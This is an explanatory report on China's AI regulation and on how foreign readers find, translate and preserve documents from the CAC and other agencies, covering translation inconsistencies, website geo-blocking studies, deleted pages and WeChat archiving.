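On 4 November 2026 English-language media reported that China was planning safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment. The reports were based on a press conference held the day before by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, mentioned the standards when asked how China would balance AI development and safety in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

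The fullest account is National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026). It covers the standards in half a sentence, which says Wang promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. In the same answer, Wang promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and regular reviews to update outdated rules. Wang also said the government would push developers to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities themselves.

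Wang also called for countries to develop safety standards together, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Wang said a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international security incident, but the bulletin does not identify the model or the incident.

It is fair to call this a plan for standards, but there was no draft to read and no timetable. National Business Daily's account doesn't mention AI escaping human control, so the framework is a much better source on that subject. The legislative part was not entirely new. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that the justice minister had promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation, and that China still had no national law specifically on AI. Merits & Tree's newsletter reports that the NDRC itself called in July for faster work on an AI law.

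Some of Wang's ideas had already appeared in documents from the CAC and TC260. For example, Wang supported regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under supervision with more room for error. The framework has a section on sandboxes, and the CAC's draft on human-like AI had encouraged providers to join a sandbox platform for safety testing.

It is unclear whether the CAC's website or WeChat account also carried the remarks. National Business Daily had a reporter at the press conference, and neither Caixin nor Sina Finance credits a CAC outlet. The plan came from the NDRC, so a reader who followed only the CAC could have missed it.

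## How foreign readers find, translate and preserve the documents

The CAC released the 2023 generative AI measures and the accompanying questions and answers only in Chinese, as Latham & Watkins noted at the time. The AI Safety Governance Framework is an exception because it has an English version. Foreign readers who don't read Chinese therefore depend on translators, regulatory databases and news reports.

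### Translators

The CAC posted its draft deep synthesis provisions on 28 January 2022, and DigiChina published an English translation a week later. Rogier Creemers translated the draft, and Graham Webster edited the translation, referring to an English version from the website China Law Translate. DigiChina linked to the CAC's page and to a copy that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had saved on 31 January. It also included the Chinese text, so readers can check a clause without opening the CAC's website.

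DigiChina translated all 25 articles of the draft but not the CAC's explanatory note, so people who read only the English miss the CAC's reasons for the rules. In the note, the CAC cites a Party plan for 2020 to 2025 that called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. It also says it prepared the draft by visiting companies, research institutes and universities and holding seminars with experts.

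The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, took much longer to translate a more recent document. The CAC and the NDRC published guidelines on the use of AI models in government on 10 October 2025, and CSET's translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), came out more than nine months later, on 30 July 2026. Like DigiChina, CSET links to both the CAC's page and an archived copy, in this case on Perma.cc, a service that preserves cited web pages.

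CSET's introduction to the guidelines is less reliable than its translation. According to the translation, for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should use only market-tested models that have completed filing. But the introduction states that the guidelines don't specify how governments should choose AI models, so someone who read only the introduction would miss that a filing number also matters to companies that want to sell to the government.

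China Law Translate is often the quickest to publish an English translation. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School founded the site, which has offered open-source translations of Chinese laws for more than a decade, according to The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025). China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is dated 13 July 2023, the day the CAC posted the Chinese text. Other sites then copied the translation, including the Australian National University's library, which holds a copy from 28 July 2023. English sources that appear to agree on what a rule requires may therefore all depend on one translation.

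### Trackers and newsrooms

The numbers in Digital Policy Alert's entries on the filing lists are accurate. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the CAC's total for the end of 2025 as 748 filed services. Subtracting the 2026 batches that Digital Policy Alert recorded from the CAC's August total also gives 748. But the tracker has no entry for the year-end figures, which MLex reported on 12 January.

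The tracker's labels are much worse. Of the 11 entries in the timeline, ten have the status "under investigation" and one "under deliberation". Neither describes a notice of completed filings, and a reader could easily think the CAC was investigating the companies. The labels presumably come from a fixed menu that suits bills and court cases better. Digital Policy Alert also says of the July 2025 notice that the CAC "implemented an order to record" AI services, when the CAC had only announced another batch. One entry classes the CAC as a data protection authority and another as "other regulatory body".

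Databases of laws have similar problems. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces China Law Translate's text in its entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The entry dates the proposal to 10 July 2024, a year after enactment. AGORA does warn that a machine wrote the entry's summary and that no editor has reviewed it.

News reports are faster but leave out more. The CAC released a draft on cyberbullying on 29 July 2026, and AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) appeared the next morning. The article, from a Singaporean news site, covers the main points. Platforms would have to trace, remove and report AI-generated abuse, companies could face fines of up to 10 million yuan, and comments were due by 28 August. But the article doesn't give the Chinese title, link to the text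 or name the CAC outlet that carried it.

Without the Chinese title, a reader can't be sure what AsiaOne means by "draft law", which could be either a statute for China's legislature to pass or a rule that the CAC can issue itself. The maximum fine suggests a statute, because it is 100 times the one in the CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI.

Chinese newsrooms are more precise about where they found a document, and some credit only the WeChat account, as Yicai did for the November 2026 filing notice. The CAC's website also had that notice, so a credit to WeChat doesn't mean the document is missing from the website.

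### What changes in translation

The terms 备案 (filing) and 登记 (registration) cause the most trouble in translation, and even official English can be inconsistent about them. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) uses "registration" for both procedures and then refers to "model filings" in the same paragraph.

| Source | 备案 | 登记 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSET, July 2026 | "filed (备案)" | – |
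| MLex, January 2026 | "record filing" | "registered" |
| Digital Policy Alert, March 2026 | "filing" | "registration" |
| Digital Policy Alert, May 2026 | "registration" | "registration" |
| Beijing Municipal Government, January 2026 | "registration", "filings" | "registered", "registrations" |

Some writers prefer to translate 备案 as "approval", with good reason. Law.asia's *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects* explains that a service that fails its security assessment cannot launch. But "approval" does not fit every use of the term. The deep synthesis draft also uses 备案 for a much simpler requirement, under which providers that catch users spreading false information must send the details to the authorities for their records. DigiChina translates both uses as "file" or "filing". CSET's approach of writing "filed" and printing the Chinese beside it is probably the safest.

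Another difficult word is 安全, which covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. CSET's translator chose between them case by case and explained this in a note. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists TC260's framework as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Security Governance", so a search for its more common English title, which uses "Safety", could miss the entry.

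The CAC has several English names, which a reader could take for three different bodies. In Article 20 of the generative AI measures, which lets the CAC have foreign services blocked, China Law Translate calls the agency the "state internet information department", while a machine translation has "national cybersecurity and informatization department". DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022) uses "cyberspace" for the same Chinese term, 网信, and an editor's note explains that this departs from DigiChina's usual style.

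The English translations of titles also vary. Most translators call the 2023 measures "interim", but Mok's paywalled translation (2023) is titled *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* calls the April 2026 rule on AI companions "Humanised", while another edition of the guide called the draft "Human-like". Searching for a document's Chinese title is much more reliable than searching for an English one.

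Article 19 of the generative AI measures is a good example of how a single word can change a legal duty. It covers what providers must explain to inspectors about their training data:

- China Law Translate, in AGORA's copy: "sources, models, types"
- A machine translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's own page, printed in April 2024: "source, scale, type"

The machine translation is correct, because the Chinese word is 规模 (scale), which shares a character with 模型 (model). A reader of the first version would not learn that inspectors can ask how much data a company used. AGORA's copy has a similar error in Article 6, where it refers to sharing "algorithm resources" although the Chinese word is 算力 (computing power).

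The machine translation also has mistakes, but they are easier to notice than those in the human version. The human version reads more fluently, so its errors are hard to spot without a second translation or the Chinese text. The machine translation begins with "make No. 15" instead of "Order No. 15", because 令 can mean either. Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* has the same error, so it probably also started as a machine translation.

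### Can foreign readers open the website?

Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested whether people abroad can open Chinese government websites. In November 2025, Brussee sent requests to 13,508 official sites through home internet connections in 14 locations, including Shanghai, which served as a baseline for telling blocked sites from broken ones. Brussee tried each site three times from each location, allowing up to 15 seconds per attempt.

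The share of sites that opened normally was 91.3% from Shanghai, 66.4% from Hong Kong and 64.9% from Taiwan. It was below half from the other 11 locations, ranging from 46.7% in the Netherlands to 49.7% in South Africa.

Most of these failures do not seem deliberate. Brussee found clear geo-blocking of American visitors on 1,125 sites, or 8.3%. Some sites' servers detected a foreign address and refused the request. Others blocked visitors earlier, through the domain name system, which computers use to look up a website's numerical address. Brussee estimates the total at about 10%, because some of the sites that timed out may also block foreigners.

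Between 38 and 40% of requests from outside mainland China timed out. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands to a government site in Shaanxi province. It reached China quickly but passed back and forth between data centres and never reached the site. Time-outs were also more common in places far from China's main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. This fits poor infrastructure better than a national policy of blocking, although Brussee could not rule out that China's censorship system slows connections by inspecting traffic.

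Brussee suggests that the deliberate blocking comes from local officials responding to pressure over cybersecurity. Chinese authorities worry that foreigners could combine harmless public documents into something sensitive, and rules the CAC helped issue in 2024 reflect this concern. Brussee acknowledges that the link between this concern and geo-blocking is circumstantial, because no public Chinese policy document mentions the practice.

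The paper doesn't show whether cac.gov.cn is affected, because Brussee publishes only totals and a few examples, and offers the results for individual sites on request. The CAC's website may not have been in the sample, which came from an official database of government websites, because the CAC is formally a Party body. The examples show that access differs among national institutions. The Supreme People's Court has blocked everyone outside mainland China from the Chinese version of its site since September 2023. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, blocked most foreign visitors for three days in May 2024 and then reopened its site.

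Other evidence suggests that foreigners can usually open the CAC's website. Brussee, who works in the Netherlands, cites a CAC page that was accessible on 25 November 2025. CSET listed the CAC's page with the government guidelines as available online in July 2026. These examples aren't proof, because researchers abroad can connect through China, but there is no comparable evidence that the CAC blocks foreign visitors.

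### Deleted pages, WeChat and archived copies

Pages can also disappear for everyone. Brussee and von Carnap (2024), in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, a report for the Berlin think tank MERICS, checked 3,863 links to policy documents from 2021 and found that 22% no longer worked by July 2023. Of all the links checked, about 11% led to websites that would not open, 9% had broken when a website changed, and only 2% led to websites that still worked normally but no longer had the document. The report's heading that 22% of documents "disappear" overstates the finding, because some may have survived at another address.

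Deliberate removal is rarer but harder to detect, especially when officials replace a document with an edited version. Three local governments in Xinjiang took down reports with population data and later reposted them without the sensitive parts. This example does not involve the CAC, but it shows that a working link does not prove the text is unchanged.

The WeChat account is harder to use for research than the website. New WeChat users have to name two existing users who can vouch for them. Brussee and von Carnap found that people without contacts on the platform could meet this requirement only by paying an intermediary. Anyone with a link can usually read a post in a browser, but searching an account's old posts is mainly practical inside the app. A post's address can also be just a string of random characters, whereas a CAC web address contains the publication date.

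Researchers can archive WeChat posts, however. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) translates a post from a Shanghai university institute's WeChat account and links to a Perma.cc copy. Legal scholars wrote the text as a proposal, and it has no legal status, although its title sounds official. CSET's full source note makes this clear to readers, who could not tell from a bare link to WeChat.

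Reprints are a useful second source. In 2022, DigiChina translated the CAC's draft enforcement procedures from a copy on the People's Daily website and archived that copy. Huanqiu's reprint of the CAC's draft on human-like AI includes the email address for comments. But a reprint may be incomplete, as with Yicai's shortened filing notice, so an archived copy of the original is better.

A good copy also preserves the details around the text. One policy database holds a saved page from 14 November 2021 with the CAC's draft regulations on network data security, showing the original web address, the posting time of 12:50 and the deadline for comments. Dated copies are especially valuable for the list of filed AI services because the CAC keeps updating the same page. Archived copies of that page and any attached files could show when a service first appeared and whether the CAC later removed it.

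### What the CAC's outlets miss

Someone who read everything on the CAC's website and WeChat account would still have an incomplete picture. Merits & Tree's newsletter for February 2026 lists six legal or regulatory developments from Chinese authorities, and only one came from the CAC or its local offices. In the July issue, three of eight did. These are one law firm's selections, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

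Technical standards are probably the most important omission for companies. The CAC's labelling rules require companies to mark AI-generated content, but a separate national standard sets out the specifications and procedures, according to DLA Piper. TC260 publishes cybersecurity standards and drafts on its own website. The 2025 safety standard that large models must meet for filing is also separate from the CAC's rules, so someone who reads only the rules can learn that a company must pass an assessment but not what the assessment requires.

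The CAC's local offices publish their own filing announcements, sometimes before the national office does, and enforce the rules themselves. *China TMT*, the law firm Bird & Bird's update for November and December 2025, reports that the CAC's Shanghai office ran its own enforcement actions on generative AI. Local governments also make policy. In July 2026, Xiamen and Hangzhou sought comments on draft regulations to promote the AI industry, and Wuhan sought comments on support for AI agents and devices.

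Other national bodies regulate AI under their own powers. In February 2026 the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition involving AI. The draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of January 2026 would put the public security authorities in charge of preventing online crime and give the CAC a supporting role. When the CAC shares responsibility, its website may still have the text. In November 2025 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security jointly published a draft on personal information at large platforms, and the notice directed readers to both agencies' websites.

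Statutes come from the legislature. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes a new article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which gives later rules a firmer legal basis but few detailed duties. The legislature also included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, so it would most likely be the first to publish a draft of a general AI law.

Court decisions are the hardest to follow from abroad. Foreign readers can't open the Supreme People's Court's Chinese site directly, and the number of judgments that courts added to the official database fell by 63% between 2020 and 2022, according to Brussee and von Carnap. Foreign readers may therefore never see the ruling in a dispute over an AI service.
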